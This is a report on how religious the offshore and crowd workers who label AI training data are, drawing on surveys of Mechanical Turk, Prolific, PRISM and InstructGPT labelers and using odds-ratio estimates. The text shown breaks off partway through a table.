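# How religious are the offshore workers who label data for AI? Evidence from Kenya, the Philippines, India and Latin America

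## The claim that labelers are secular, and how it can be tested

Developers train a large language model first on a large amount of text and then on data that people are paid to produce. These workers tag pictures, score comments for abuse, write sample answers and choose the better of two replies. They are called labelers, annotators, raters or data workers; this report uses "labelers". Often a vendor, which is a company or platform such as Sama, Appen or Scale AI, finds the workers and sells their work to the developer.

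Models trained this way tend to answer moral questions without mentioning God. An Economist article, *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests* (2026), reports that OpenAI's models gave more secular answers than survey respondents in any country. Some commentators attribute this to the labelers, arguing that the people who picked the answers were secular. But Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* names Kenya, India, the Philippines and Venezuela among the places where AI companies have gone for cheaper labor, and these countries are generally considered religious. If the labelers there are as religious as their neighbors, their work should push models toward religious answers.

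### Who makes the claim

The secular-labeler claim has two parts. The first is that people who label AI training data are less religious than the public. The second is that this difference helps explain why models give secular answers. Someone can accept the first and still reject the second.

The most careful version comes from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and compared each model's distribution of answers with that of each of 60 demographic groups. To score a question, they numbered the answer options in order and measured how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn the model's answers into the group's. They divided this distance by its largest possible value and subtracted the result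 from 1. A group's score is the average over all questions, and 1 means a perfect match.

Base models, trained only on internet text, came closest to Americans with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback came closest to people who were liberal, well-off and well-educated, and had no religion or one other than Buddhism, Islam or Hinduism. Santurkar and colleagues noted that these groups "line up with" the labelers OpenAI had surveyed for InstructGPT, an early model of this kind. Those labelers were mostly young, white or Southeast Asian, and college-educated. The researchers also guessed that people who often attend religious services may be hard to recruit through the usual vendors.

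Santurkar and colleagues claim much less than others have attributed to them. They cite labelers' age, ethnicity and schooling, but not their religion. In a footnote, they decline to conclude anything about the labelers behind OpenAI's commercial models, because OpenAI has published neither the data nor details of the workforce.

Some of the paper's other results are hard to reconcile with the claim. AI21's feedback-trained model stayed close to the base models, so human feedback does not always produce the shift. The two OpenAI models with the most liberal profile, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, gave answers closer to those of conservatives on questions about religion. And every model matched frequent worshippers poorly, including the base models, which had no labelers ranking their answers, as far as anyone outside the companies knows. At least part of that mismatch must come from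 the training text or the way the models were tested.

Popular versions of the claim omit the footnote. *More biases of AI models* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True about The Economist's survey of 25 models, says that trainers pick the replies that suit their own ideology and that the model then learns their slant. The post then blames "academics with a liberal bent", which conflates the researchers who design a model with the people who are paid piece rates to rank its replies.

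The investor Tunguz discusses the same survey on his blog. He notes that GPT-4o, from San Francisco, and DeepSeek R1, from Hangzhou, land almost on the same spot, and he credits shared training data and "similar labelers". He gives no evidence about who labeled for either company. Two of DeepSeek's own models lie at opposite ends of the secular–traditional axis on the same chart, and he attributes that difference to "post-training choices" instead. Shared data and similar labelers explain little if he cites them only when models agree.

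Developers have also worried about labelers' bias. New Atlas quoted an OpenAI speaker who was "most nervous about" the bias of the people giving human feedback, though the remark was about bias in general, not religion.

### Claims that are easy to confuse with it

The claim that models give secular answers is separate, and it can be true whoever labeled the data. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models 150 everyday ethical questions and counted any mention of a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader. About 8% of answers contained one. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports that the models mentioned religion in 5%–16% of answers, depending on the topic, while Americans expected it to come up in 45%–59% of cases.

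The gap is real, but the benchmark overstates it because the researchers kept only the 150 of 343 questions on which expectation and model behavior differed most. An earlier study, *Measuring Spiritual Values and Bias of Large Language Models* (2024), started from the hypothesis that models are secular but found that their spiritual values were "very diverse".

Wingate and colleagues suggest that the silence about religion comes from alignment incentives, safety policies and a habit of therapeutic or procedural advice. They do not suggest that labelers lack religion. Wingate told Sinai and Synapses in an interview that nobody outside the companies can see the training data or the alignment procedures. He thinks the silence may have emerged without anyone planning it.

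Syed Ishtiaque Ahmed, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues in The Immanent Frame's *The disciplinary soul of AI* that the labeling instructions are secular, which is a separate claim from saying that the labelers are. His team watched six labelers in Bangladesh, three Hindu and three Muslim, rate more than four thousand posts about religious friction for toxicity on a scale from one to ten. One post said that hijab and peace do not go together and that readers should pick one and ban the other. The labeling software had prompts about explicit threats and named targets. The post had neither, so the prompts pointed to a score of two or three, but the labeler read the post as a threat of elimination.

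If Ahmed is right, devout workers can produce secular data, and we will learn little about the labels by counting believers among the labelers. His evidence is an essayist's account of one room, written with a strong view of what it means, but it describes a mechanism missing from the claim that labelers are secular.

Waleed Kadous, who built a chatbot for Muslims, criticizes a different set of rules, the documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI set out how their models should behave. He complains in *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests* that these documents mostly "omit religion". They come from the developers' staff.

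*The religion problem in AI alignment*, a forum essay, is also about staff. It argues that many AI researchers are atheists with a blind spot for religious values. Its main figure comes from a 2019 survey of effective altruists, in which 86% of respondents were atheist, agnostic or non-religious. Effective altruism is a movement devoted to doing good by calculation, and many of its members work in AI safety. The figure describes that movement, and no one has reported that labelers in Nairobi or Manila belong to it in any significant number.

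### Kinds of labeling, and where a moral view can get in

Most labeling has no moral content. Scale AI's *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) lists tasks such as tracking objects in video, transcribing speech, tagging the sound of a siren and marking abnormal heart rates. Religious and secular labelers will draw the same box around a cyclist. A country whose labelers mainly draw boxes for self-driving cars could supply a huge number of labelers and have almost no influence on how a chatbot talks about grief.

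Toxicity labels are different because the labeler has to decide whether a comment is hateful or merely rude, and a believer and an unbeliever may judge a remark about a prophet or a headscarf differently. These labels teach a model what to avoid. The task resembles content moderation, in which workers review users' posts for removal, and the same vendors often sell both services. But a moderator's decision is about whether to take down a post, and it reaches a model only if someone later uses it as training data.

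Writing demonstrations gives labelers more freedom than any other kind of labeling, because they compose the answer that a model should imitate. A labeler who would tell a widow to pray can write that, unless the guidelines forbid it or a reviewer rejects it.

In preference ranking, the labeler reads two or more replies to the same prompt and chooses the best. She can choose only among replies the model has produced, so if none mentions prayer, the data won't show that she wanted one that did. On the AllFaith questions, compiled by Wingate and colleagues, more than nine in ten answers mention nothing religious. Labelers may have more influence over the topics. The survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that in most early projects the people who judged the replies had also written the prompts, so their own concerns helped determine which topics came up.

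Rankings matter because of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes a sequence of four steps:

1. Labelers rank several outputs of a language model by some criterion, such as which is less harmful.
2. The developer merges their rankings into one, for instance by majority rule.
3. The developer fits a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply people would prefer.
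4. The developer adjusts the language model so that its replies score well on the reward model.

After the third step, developers don't need to ask the labelers again. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the reward model automates human judgment so that developers can apply it at scale. A fairly small group's preferences can therefore shape a very large number of replies. Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the rankings, but they still depend on somebody's preferences.

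The labelers whose religion could matter are those who write demonstrations, rank replies or judge toxicity. A figure for "AI labelers" that also counts people who tag street scenes is a poor guide to how religious this group is.

### The counter-argument in four steps

The case against the secular-labeler claim runs as follows:

1. Much labeling takes place in countries such as Kenya, the Philippines and India.
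2. People in those countries are much more religious than Americans.
3. The labelers there are therefore religious too.
4. Their beliefs affect the labels they give, and the labels affect what a model answers.

The secular-labeler claim requires both that labelers are secular and that their beliefs pass to the model. The third step is enough to refute the first part, at least for those countries. If the fourth step holds, religious labelers should make models more religious, which makes secular answers harder to explain. If it fails, the labelers' religion makes no difference to the answers, so the second part is false too.

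### Where labelers live

Vendors and developers disclose very little about which workers label data for which models. A 2023 investigation by The Verge, cited by Privacy International, found Kenyan labelers on Remotasks who did not know that the platform belonged to Scale AI. Neither company's website mentioned the other. Projects had code names such as "Crab Generation", and some workers could not tell what their labels were for. Researchers cannot learn whose model is being trained by interviewing workers who don't know.

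Developers were briefly more open. *Decoding Alignment* finds that "a few early initiatives", including OpenAI's InstructGPT, gave considerable detail about how they hired, trained and screened labelers. After ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI wrote that it instructed reviewers in its guidelines not to favor any political group, and that it was working to share aggregated demographic information about the reviewers.

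The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. It calls collecting this data one of the "most opaque pieces of the pipeline".

The information vendors publish tends to concern the United States. Scale AI concedes in its report that "relatively little is known" about labelers. In its survey of American labelers, 84% had at least a bachelor's degree and 65% were under 44. It estimates that the industry gave earning opportunities to nearly 200,000 people in the country in 2024. Scale AI sells labeling, so it has an interest in how the workforce looks. Even so, its figures are a reason not to assume that all labelers are abroad. If American graduates do much of the ranking on moral questions, religion in Kenya matters less to the puzzle than it seems to.

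No public register counts labelers by country, largely because of how the trade works. Platforms mostly use contractors, who do not appear on a payroll as labelers. Many people work on several platforms at once, which Scale AI's report had to correct for in its American count. Subsidiaries make it hard to tell which vendor a worker works for, and confidentiality hides which developers the vendor supplies.

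Labeling work also moves between countries, so even an accurate count would soon be out of date. According to Privacy International, a labeler in Kenya described tasks drying up there while they went to Nepal and the Philippines. The word "labeler" covers more than one occupation, too. *AAPOR short course 2026* (Eckman, 2026) lists crowdworkers, doctors, lawyers, graduate students and language models among those who label training data.

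### How religious those countries are

Surveys measure religion in several ways, which can give different results. Affiliation is the religion a person names. Religiosity is how strongly they believe and practise, and pollsters usually measure it by asking how often people pray and how important religion is in their lives. Unaffiliated people name no religion, but many still believe in God. Affiliation can fall quickly in a country where people keep praying, and the unaffiliated share then overstates how secular they are.

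Wingate and colleagues cite a Pew estimate that 75%–80% of people worldwide identify with a religion, and Wingate said in an interview with Sinai and Synapses that roughly 60% call religion very important. Americans are a reasonable benchmark for "the public" in most versions of the secular-labeler claim. In the AllFaith survey of 1,125 Americans, the most common answer was Catholic, at 21.9%, followed by "nothing in particular" at 18.3%.

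The broadest comparison for labeling countries is the map The Economist drew from the World Values Survey, which has been conducted in more than 100 countries since 1981. According to Why Evolution Is True, the map places Latin America, Africa and many Islamic countries in the traditional half and most Western democracies in the secular half. Most AI models are further toward the secular end than the Western countries. The exception is Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which comes out more traditional than nearly every country.

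That supports the counter-argument's second step for Kenya and Latin America at the regional level, but the evidence is coarse. The traditional–secular axis also includes attitudes to authority and national pride, so a position on it does not measure prayer or belief. Regional positions also hide differences between countries, which matter a good deal in Latin America, where a labeler might live in Argentina or Venezuela.

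How people connect religion with right and wrong is more relevant to a labeler's work than their religious affiliation is. A 2025 survey in 25 countries asked whether a person must believe in God to be moral, and views varied widely (Pew Research Center, 2026). Two labelers who both identify as Catholic may disagree about whether an answer about adultery needs to mention God.

### From a country to a hiring pool

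Using a national figure to describe the labelers is an ecological inference, which means drawing a conclusion about individuals from the average of a group they belong to. The conclusion can be completely wrong. If 2% of a country's 50 million adults are religiously unaffiliated, that is a million people, and many labeling offices could be staffed with unaffiliated people alone. The national average can't rule this out, but it does let us calculate how strongly hiring would have to sort people by religion for it to happen.

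The starting point is a pool whose labelers are, in religion, a random draw from their countries. Its expected unaffiliated share is

$$U=\sum_c w_c\,u_c$$

where $w_c$ is country $c$'s share of the labelers and $u_c$ is the unaffiliated share of its adults. Suppose half of an invented pool lives in a country where 2% are unaffiliated, 30% in a country where 10% are, and 20% in one where 30% are. The three contributions are 1, 3 and 6 percentage points, so $U$ is 10%. The most secular country has a fifth of the labelers and supplies more than half of the unaffiliated ones. For this reason a mistake about the number of labelers in the United States or Western Europe can throw the estimate off further than a mistake about Kenya.

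Ideally $w_c$ would count relevant labels rather than workers, since a few people may do most of the ranking. Vendors don't publish those label counts either.

Real hiring is not a random draw. The selection odds ratio expresses how far it departs from one. It is the odds that a labeler is unaffiliated, divided by the same odds among all adults of the country:

$$r=\frac{p/(1-p)}{u/(1-u)}\qquad\text{so that}\qquad p=\frac{r\,u}{1-u+r\,u}$$

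Here $p$ is the unaffiliated share among the country's labelers. A ratio of 1 means that labelers are as likely to be unaffiliated as their compatriots. In the earlier example, where 2% of the country is unaffiliated, labelers with three times the usual odds of being unaffiliated (a ratio of 3) would have an unaffiliated share of about 6%. A share of 29% would require a ratio of about 20. The table repeats the calculation for other invented countries.

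| Unaffiliated adults in the country | Unaffiliated labelers if the ratio is 3 | Ratio needed to reach 29% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 40 |
| 2% | 5.8% | 20 |
| 5% | 13.6% | 7.8 |
| 10% | 25.0% | 3.7 |
| 20% | 42.9% | 1.6 |

The claim that labelers are secular is much easier to believe of a country at the bottom of the table, where a fifth of adults have no religion, than of one at the top, where almost everyone has a religion. Ordinary differences between labelers and the public would be enough to make a workforce look secular in the first country, but the differences would have to be extraordinary in the second.

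Labeling work surely selects for less religious people to some degree. *Decoding Alignment* reports that the vast majority of labelers in the projects it surveyed were under 35 and highly educated, and in many countries young and educated people are less observant. Developers also screen for schooling. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) used a sample of American adults from the crowd platform Prolific that was 31% Protestant, compared with 46% of the US public, which is a difference in odds of about a factor of two. Selection may work differently in Nairobi, but a ratio of 20 would require far stronger selection than this.

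Majority rule favors the larger group. Suppose 29% of a pool is religiously unaffiliated, and the developer gives each item to three labelers at random and keeps the majority's verdict. The unaffiliated will outnumber the others on only about 20% of items, so if belief decided the votes, they would lose most of them.

### From a belief to a model's answer

The AllFaith survey gives some reason to think that labelers' religious beliefs would affect how they rank answers. Americans who were more religious expected more religion in answers to the same questions. But non-religious respondents also gave moderate scores, so even a wholly secular pool of labelers would not necessarily mark down an answer for mentioning a priest. The respondents were members of the public stating what they expected, not workers paid to follow a guideline.

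*AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024) argues that paid labelers, even when they come from all over the world, have an incentive to rate by the values they think their mostly Western employers want. In the room that Ahmed describes, most of the labelers were students from low-income families, a recruiter walked between the desks, and everyone understood that they could lose the work if they hesitated. A Kenyan Pentecostal who guesses that an American client dislikes preaching may rank the secular answer higher despite her own view. The argument is plausible, but it isn't evidence of how often labelers do this.

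An experiment on politics, rather than religion, has tested whether labels change a model's answers. For *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026), researchers trained pairs of initially identical models on the same questions and candidate replies, varying only the political make-up of the people giving feedback. They then tested the pairs on 160 opinion questions that were not used in training. In all three model families, the paired models chose different answers to some of them, and the difference was largest for Qwen and smallest for Mistral.

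Individual answers did not always shift in the direction of the feedback. Because the researchers trained no pairs of models on identical feedback, some of the separation may be due to chance in the training. Still, the results are good evidence that the make-up of a feedback pool can matter. Labelers' religion might have a similar effect, or religion might come up so rarely in the candidate replies that labelers have little chance to express a preference about it.

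Some projects don't use human labelers to rank responses, so there is no one at that stage whose religion could be surveyed. Collecting human preferences is expensive, and many newcomers to RLHF use rankings from another AI model or take a ready-made reward model, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Labelers' beliefs could still have an indirect influence if they shaped the model that supplies the rankings, but the new developer did not hire those labelers and may know nothing about them.

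## What Mechanical Turk and Prolific workers said about their religion

Researchers need a vendor's help to ask its labelers about religion, but they can directly ask workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, two websites where people do small tasks for pay. They post a questionnaire as a task, just as a developer would post a batch of comments to rate. Social scientists have done this for years because it is cheap, and some of their questionnaires include questions about religion.

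On Mechanical Turk, workers see a list of tasks with the pay and the expected time, pick one, and enter a code at the end to get paid. Most of what researchers have learned there concerns the United States and India. *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* (Posch, Bleier and colleagues, 2018) reports that Americans and Indians make up more than 80% of the workers, probably because Amazon paid people elsewhere only in gift cards.

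### American workers on Mechanical Turk

Lewis, Djupe and colleagues (2015), in *The (Non) Religion of Mechanical Turk Workers*, called religion the "most glaring demographic difference" between the platform's workers and the US population. They compared five samples of workers with a sample of students and with the 2012 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. The worker samples consistently leaned toward having no religion, with significantly more secular people and fewer Catholics and evangelical Protestants than the country as a whole.

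Among people who named a religion, the researchers also compared how religious the Mechanical Turk workers and the general population were, and how religiosity related to party loyalty in each group. They found many similarities and a few important differences. Mechanical Turk seems to differ mainly in having too few believers, such as Catholics, so a developer who hired there would get fewer religious workers, but they would generally be about as devout as believers elsewhere.

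*Recruiting large online samples in the United States and India* (Boas, Christenson and Glick, 2018) reports on an online questionnaire given in the autumn of 2015 to about 1,000 Americans from each of three sources: Mechanical Turk, Facebook advertisements and a commercial panel from the survey company Qualtrics. The questionnaire included a GSS question on the respondent's "religious preference", with the options Protestant, Catholic, Jewish, some other religion and no religion. Of the 979 Mechanical Turk workers, 47% named a religion, compared with 79% of Americans in the 2014 GSS.

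Burnham, Piedmont and Le (2018), in *Who is Mturk?*, found something similar when they pooled three samples totaling 1,707 American workers. The workers were close to the US population in gender and race, but 38.3% were atheists or agnostics, nearly twice the 21% of Americans with no religion in the 2014 GSS. The 38.3% also excludes people who believe in something but belong to no religion, whom the GSS figure includes.

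These studies all appeared before ChatGPT, the earliest by seven years. They describe people who were available for hire on a platform, not people who ranked answers for a current model. Boas and colleagues didn't ask respondents whether they also labeled data, and workers who like political surveys may not be the ones who rate chatbot replies.

### How strong the selection is

The figures from 2014 and 2015 are enough to calculate the selection odds ratio, which compares the workers' odds of being unaffiliated with the public's. If 47% of workers name a religion, 53% don't, and for the public the shares are 79% and 21%:

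$$r=\frac{0.53/0.47}{0.21/0.79}=\frac{1.128}{0.266}\approx 4.2$$

Allowing only for sampling error among the workers, the ratio could be anywhere from about 3.7 to 4.8. As a rough check, Burnham and colleagues' figure gives a ratio of at least 2.3 if all the atheists and agnostics in their sample would answer "no religion". Including the other unaffiliated workers would raise it.

Boas and colleagues also recruited 626 more Mechanical Turk workers over 40 and about as many extra people through Facebook, then weighted each sample to match the census on age, sex and region. The table gives the unweighted and weighted results, with ratios calculated from their percentages.

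| Source of respondents | No religion | Ratio | No religion after weighting | Ratio after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 53% | 4.2 | 42% | 2.7 |
| Facebook advertisements | 36% | 2.1 | 41% | 2.6 |
| Qualtrics panel | 25% | 1.3 | 22% | 1.1 |

The unweighted ratio is the right one for describing a labeling pool, because developers take the workers they get and don't correct for age. The weighted ratio shows how much of the gap remains after adjusting for the workers' age, sex and region. This adjustment removes about a third of the gap in percentage points.

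Politics and education track the religious gap between these samples and the public better than age does. The Facebook respondents were 65 years old on average, because Facebook's software kept showing the advertisement to the people most likely to finish the survey, yet they were clearly less religious than the public. The Qualtrics respondents averaged 38 and were nearly as religious as the public. Both the Facebook and Mechanical Turk respondents were much more liberal and better educated than Americans in general, while the Qualtrics panel was closer to the public on both counts.

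The web form can account for only a few points of the gap between the workers and the GSS respondents, unless the Qualtrics panel attracted unusually religious people. GSS interviewers questioned people in person in 2014, and some Americans may say they have no religion on a web form when they wouldn't say so to an interviewer. But the Qualtrics respondents filled in the same web form as the workers, and 75% of them named a religion.

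Affiliation is also the easiest part of religion for an online sample to get right. In *Switch to Web-Based Surveys During COVID-19 Pandemic Left Out the Most Religious*, Schnabel, Bock and Hout (2024) examined the GSS's own move online, when its response rate fell to 17%. They tracked people the survey had interviewed before and found that much of an apparent collapse in religion came from a change in who responded. The losses were heaviest among people with strong affiliations and those who take the Bible literally. An online pool with the right number of Protestants may therefore still have too few of the most devout ones. Comparing today's workers with a recent web survey could also understate how secular the workers are, because the web survey is missing devout people too, a problem the 2014 benchmark doesn't have.

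The American polling organization PRRI (2026) found that the religiously unaffiliated share of Americans rose from 21% in 2013 to 28% in 2025 and has recently leveled off. If the odds ratio were still 4.2, about 62% of American workers on Mechanical Turk would now be unaffiliated. This projection uses an old ratio, and the platform's workforce may have changed too.

Prolific seems to select in the same direction, because the *Chain of Alignment* sample has a shortage of Protestants. But that shortage doesn't show how many participants were unaffiliated, so we can't use the sample for a second estimate of the ratio.

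The first part of the secular-labeler claim holds for American crowdworkers, who are much less religious than the public but not uniformly secular. If three labelers decided each item by majority vote and each voted according to belief, the unaffiliated would win on about 54% of items in this pool, compared with about 11% if the labelers were drawn at random from the American public of 2014.

The workers also fit most of the profile that Santurkar and colleagues found in OpenAI's models, except for income. The models' answers resembled those of well-off Americans, but the workers reported lower incomes than the public. If the models had simply copied labelers like these, their answers should have resembled those of people with lower incomes.

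### Whether the ratio holds abroad

With an odds ratio of 4.2, 51% of workers would be religiously unaffiliated in a country where 20% of adults are, 32% where 10% are, and 8% where 2% are. So even if selection into labeling were as strong as it is on Mechanical Turk, labelers in a very religious country would still be overwhelmingly religious.

That calculation assumes that labeling work attracts secular people everywhere as strongly as it did on one American website. There is little reason to trust this assumption, because the ratio varied even within the United States. Surveys that asked the same questions in the same months, but recruited people online in three different ways, gave unweighted ratios between 1.3 and 4.2. A vendor that hires people to work in an office recruits differently from all three.

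In countries where admitting to no religion is risky, people may give an interviewer the expected answer, which lowers the unaffiliated share in national surveys. If labelers answered an anonymous form more freely, the ratio would be high even if they were no less religious than their neighbors.

India is the only place where the same researchers, Boas and colleagues, tried the same platform. Between November 2 and December 14, 2015, they surveyed 1,003 Indian workers on Mechanical Turk and paid them 31 cents each. They asked "What is your religion?" and offered Hindu, Muslim, Christian, Sikh, Buddhist, Jain, other and none. They then compared the workers with the Indian public on education, age, income, sex, marriage and caste, but their comparison tables omit the religion answers, which would give a ratio for India.

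The traits they did report show that the same platform can attract people with below-average incomes in one country and above-average incomes in another. American workers had somewhat lower incomes than the public, while the Indian workers' households typically took in 10,000–20,000 rupees a month, compared with 3,000–4,000 for the country as a whole. The Indian workers were 32 years old on average, two-thirds were men, and their schooling was between a bachelor's and a master's degree. The survey was in English, and almost all took it on a desktop computer, which few Indian households owned.

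The Indian workers also differed from the Americans in their politics. Among American workers who had voted in 2012, 71% had chosen Barack Obama, compared with 58% in the GSS. Among Indian workers who had voted in 2014, 61% had chosen the Bharatiya Janata Party, a Hindu nationalist party, compared with 32% in a national election study. A vote for that party doesn't measure belief or practice. But because American workers leaned toward the Democrats, among whom the religiously unaffiliated are common, and Indian workers leaned toward a party that appeals to religious identity, it would be odd to assume that both groups had moved away from religion to the same extent.

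The workers came mostly from two states, which complicates any comparison with India's population. Tamil Nadu had 47% of the workers and 6% of the population, and Kerala had 21% of the workers and 3% of the population. Uttar Pradesh had only 1% of the workers but 17% of the population. Kerala has far larger Christian and Muslim minorities than India as a whole, so the workers could easily be less Hindu than the country without being less religious.

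Boas and colleagues found little clustering among the workers in the south, who were spread across the two states. Chennai, the region's call-center hub, was only slightly overrepresented. We would expect more clustering if firms ran "factories" with many workers doing surveys in one building, which was a popular explanation for the concentration in the south. These workers are therefore a poor stand-in for the Indians whom vendors hire to work together in labeling centers.

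Even with the religion figures, a small unaffiliated group would be hard to measure this way. A third of the Indian workers failed a test of whether they had read the instructions, compared with 7% of the Americans. If that third had picked at random from the religion question's eight options, about 4% of the Indian sample would have chosen "no religion" by accident. The real error would be smaller, because people who fail one test don't necessarily answer every question at random. But in a country where nearly everybody has a religion, false answers from even 1% of the sample could double the unaffiliated share, and therefore the ratio.

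### The PRISM participants

Participants in one international study both stated their religion and rated chatbot answers. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries in late 2023, and paid them £9 an hour. Participants wrote prompts to 21 language models, scored the answers on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and kept talking to the model they liked best. The researchers asked them to spend some conversations on their values, with religion among the suggested topics, and some on issues that divide people where they live. Participants got no guidelines on what makes a good answer, so they had more room to follow their own convictions than most paid labelers do.

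Because no fixed list of religions suits the whole world, Kirk and colleagues let people describe their affiliation in their own words, and received 137 different descriptions. A language model sorted these into groups, and two of the researchers checked the sorting by hand. They disagreed on five descriptions and settled those by discussion. When someone mentioned a religion but also said they didn't believe, the researchers generally counted the religion, so they would count a person who wrote "Jewish, but an atheist" as Jewish. This rule makes the religious groups look somewhat larger than a question about belief would.

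The result was a largely non-religious pool:

| Religion, as coded from participants' own words | Participants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-religious | 762 | 50.8% |
| Christian | 487 | 32.5% |
| Agnostic | 71 | 4.7% |
| Jewish | 42 | 2.8% |
| Muslim | 31 | 2.1% |
| Spiritual | 18 | 1.2% |
| Buddhist | 12 | 0.8% |
| Hindu | 5 | 0.3% |
| Other groups, or preferred not to say | 72 | 4.8% |

With the agnostics and the "spiritual" included, 57% had no affiliation. The group's makeup was similar two years later, when Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the participants for *PRISM-X* and 50.9% of them were non-religious. Because these were the same people, the figure doesn't confirm the original one, but it suggests that believers and unbelievers were about equally willing to return. The researchers had by then trained a version of Meta's Llama model on the whole pool's ratings,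 so these religion figures describe people whose preferences shaped a model.

PRISM is evidence against inferring belief from location. Its participants gave feedback and were born in 75 countries, across every inhabited continent. Religious people were not a majority of them, though someone who knew only their birthplaces might well have guessed otherwise. A country's average is a weak guide to the beliefs of Prolific workers, who are internet users with good English and chose this task for the hourly pay.

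How widely the lesson applies depends on where the participants came from. Three-quarters were born in the United States, the United Kingdom, the rest of Europe, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. There were 146 from Latin America and the Caribbean, 118 from Africa, 60 from Asia and 50 from the Middle East, nearly all of them Israelis. The shares living in the Philippines and Bangladesh both round to zero. A pool with this mix would be fairly secular even if its members had been drawn at random from each country's population.

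We can also learn almost nothing from the total about the 324 participants from the more religious regions of Africa, Asia and Latin America. If all of them had named a religion, the overall share with no religion would still be 57% as long as 72% of everyone else had none. If none of them had a religion, the same total would require 45% of everyone else to have none. Both figures are believable for Western crowdworkers, given the 53% on Mechanical Turk.

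Kirk and colleagues list religion and region separately in their demographic tables, but they have released each participant's data, so other researchers can break down religion by region. This would be a useful but limited check on the country averages, because the African group is small and most of the regional groups come from only a few countries.

Their comparison with five earlier feedback projects shows how rarely anyone has recorded labelers' religion. It has rows for age, gender, ethnicity, education and sexual orientation, but none for religion. It does show that in two projects from Anthropic, everyone whose location the researchers report lived in the United States, and in one from DeepMind everyone lived in the United Kingdom. Evidence about American crowdworkers therefore bears on Anthropic's early labelers much more directly than any survey of Kenya or India. But one of the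 Anthropic projects got more than 80% of its feedback from 28 people, and a group that small can differ a lot from the platform average by chance.

### The survey that left religion out

The best opportunity to measure religion among workers in the countries where vendors hire came in 2016 and 2017, when Posch and colleagues surveyed workers on CrowdFlower (later renamed Figure Eight). CrowdFlower and Mechanical Turk together held most of the market for very small tasks, but CrowdFlower's workforce was far more international. An earlier survey had found that fewer than 3% of its workers were American.

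Posch and colleagues sought 900 responses from each of ten countries in the autumn of 2016, and another 900 from each the following summer. The countries were the United States, Germany, Spain, Brazil, Russia, Mexico, India, Indonesia, the Philippines and Venezuela, which was the most active country on the platform when the work began. After discarding responses from people who failed attention checks, the researchers had 11,946 left. They asked about gender, age, marital status, household size, education, employment and income, but not about religion.

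Their other answers give some idea of how the platform selected people. In every country most workers were under 35 and at least 30% had a bachelor's degree, with the highest shares of graduates in India and the Philippines. Other traits varied sharply between countries. Most Indian workers were men, while slightly more than half of the Filipinos were women. Filipino workers were more than twice as likely as those in any other country to live in a household of more than seven people. Young graduates in the United States are more likely than other Americans to have no religion, but the same may not be true of these Filipino workers, because a young graduate in a home that size may be under more pressure to keep up the family's religion than an American graduate living alone. No one asked the workers whether they had kept it up.

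## The labelers of OpenAI's InstructGPT

OpenAI published the nationalities of one group of labelers, those who trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors hired on Upwork, a website for freelancers, and through Scale AI. Scale AI (2022) says some were freelancers OpenAI hired itself and others were specialized labelers Scale recruited. Neither company says how many were in each group.

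Moral views can matter in the kinds of work these labelers did. They wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked four to nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. They also wrote most of the prompts for the example answers, although the researchers produced many of those by varying the same template.

### What the survey recorded

About half of OpenAI's labelers, 19 people, answered its voluntary, anonymous survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Indian, Uruguayan and Zimbabwean labelers made up 5% each.

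The percentages suggest that 18 people answered this question: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of the other seven countries. Four out of 18 is 22% and three out of 18 is 17%, while out of 19 they would be 21% and 16%. The fit isn't exact, because one out of 18 rounds to 6%, not the reported 5%. But the gender percentages also match 18 answers, so one of the 19 seems to have skipped each question.

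Fourteen of the 19 respondents were under 35, and 17 had a university degree, including seven with a master's.

Ouyang and colleagues say that their labelers mostly lived in the United States or Southeast Asia, and ten of the 19 respondents gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian. But only four respondents were Filipino, and no other Southeast Asian nationality is listed. The published list of ethnicities has no South Asian category, so the Bangladeshis and the Indian probably chose Southeast Asian. The distinction matters for religion because Bangladesh is mostly Muslim and the Philippines is mostly Catholic.

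The published results cover the labelers' gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not their religion, which has to be inferred.

### An estimate from nationality

We can use the religiously unaffiliated share of each country's population to estimate how many of the 18 had no religion. PRRI puts that share at 28% in the United States. Canada's 2021 census found 35%, and Evangelical Focus' *A world with more Muslims and 'nones'* quotes a Pew estimate of 52% for Uruguay in 2020. For Brazil and Colombia, the table uses 16%, a 2020 polling average for Latin America.

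The remaining figures are assumptions. Few people in the Philippines, Bangladesh or India say they have no religion, so if 1% is wrong for these countries, it is probably too high. The figures for Zimbabwe and Albania are rougher guesses, but each applies to only one person.

The last column applies Mechanical Turk's selection odds ratio of 4.2 to every country.

| Nationality | Labelers | Unaffiliated in the country | Expected unaffiliated labelers | Expected if the ratio is 4.2 |
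|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filipino, Bangladeshi, Indian | 9 | 1% (assumed) | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| American | 3 | 28% | 0.84 | 1.86 |
| Uruguayan | 1 | 52% | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Canadian | 1 | 35% | 0.35 | 0.69 |
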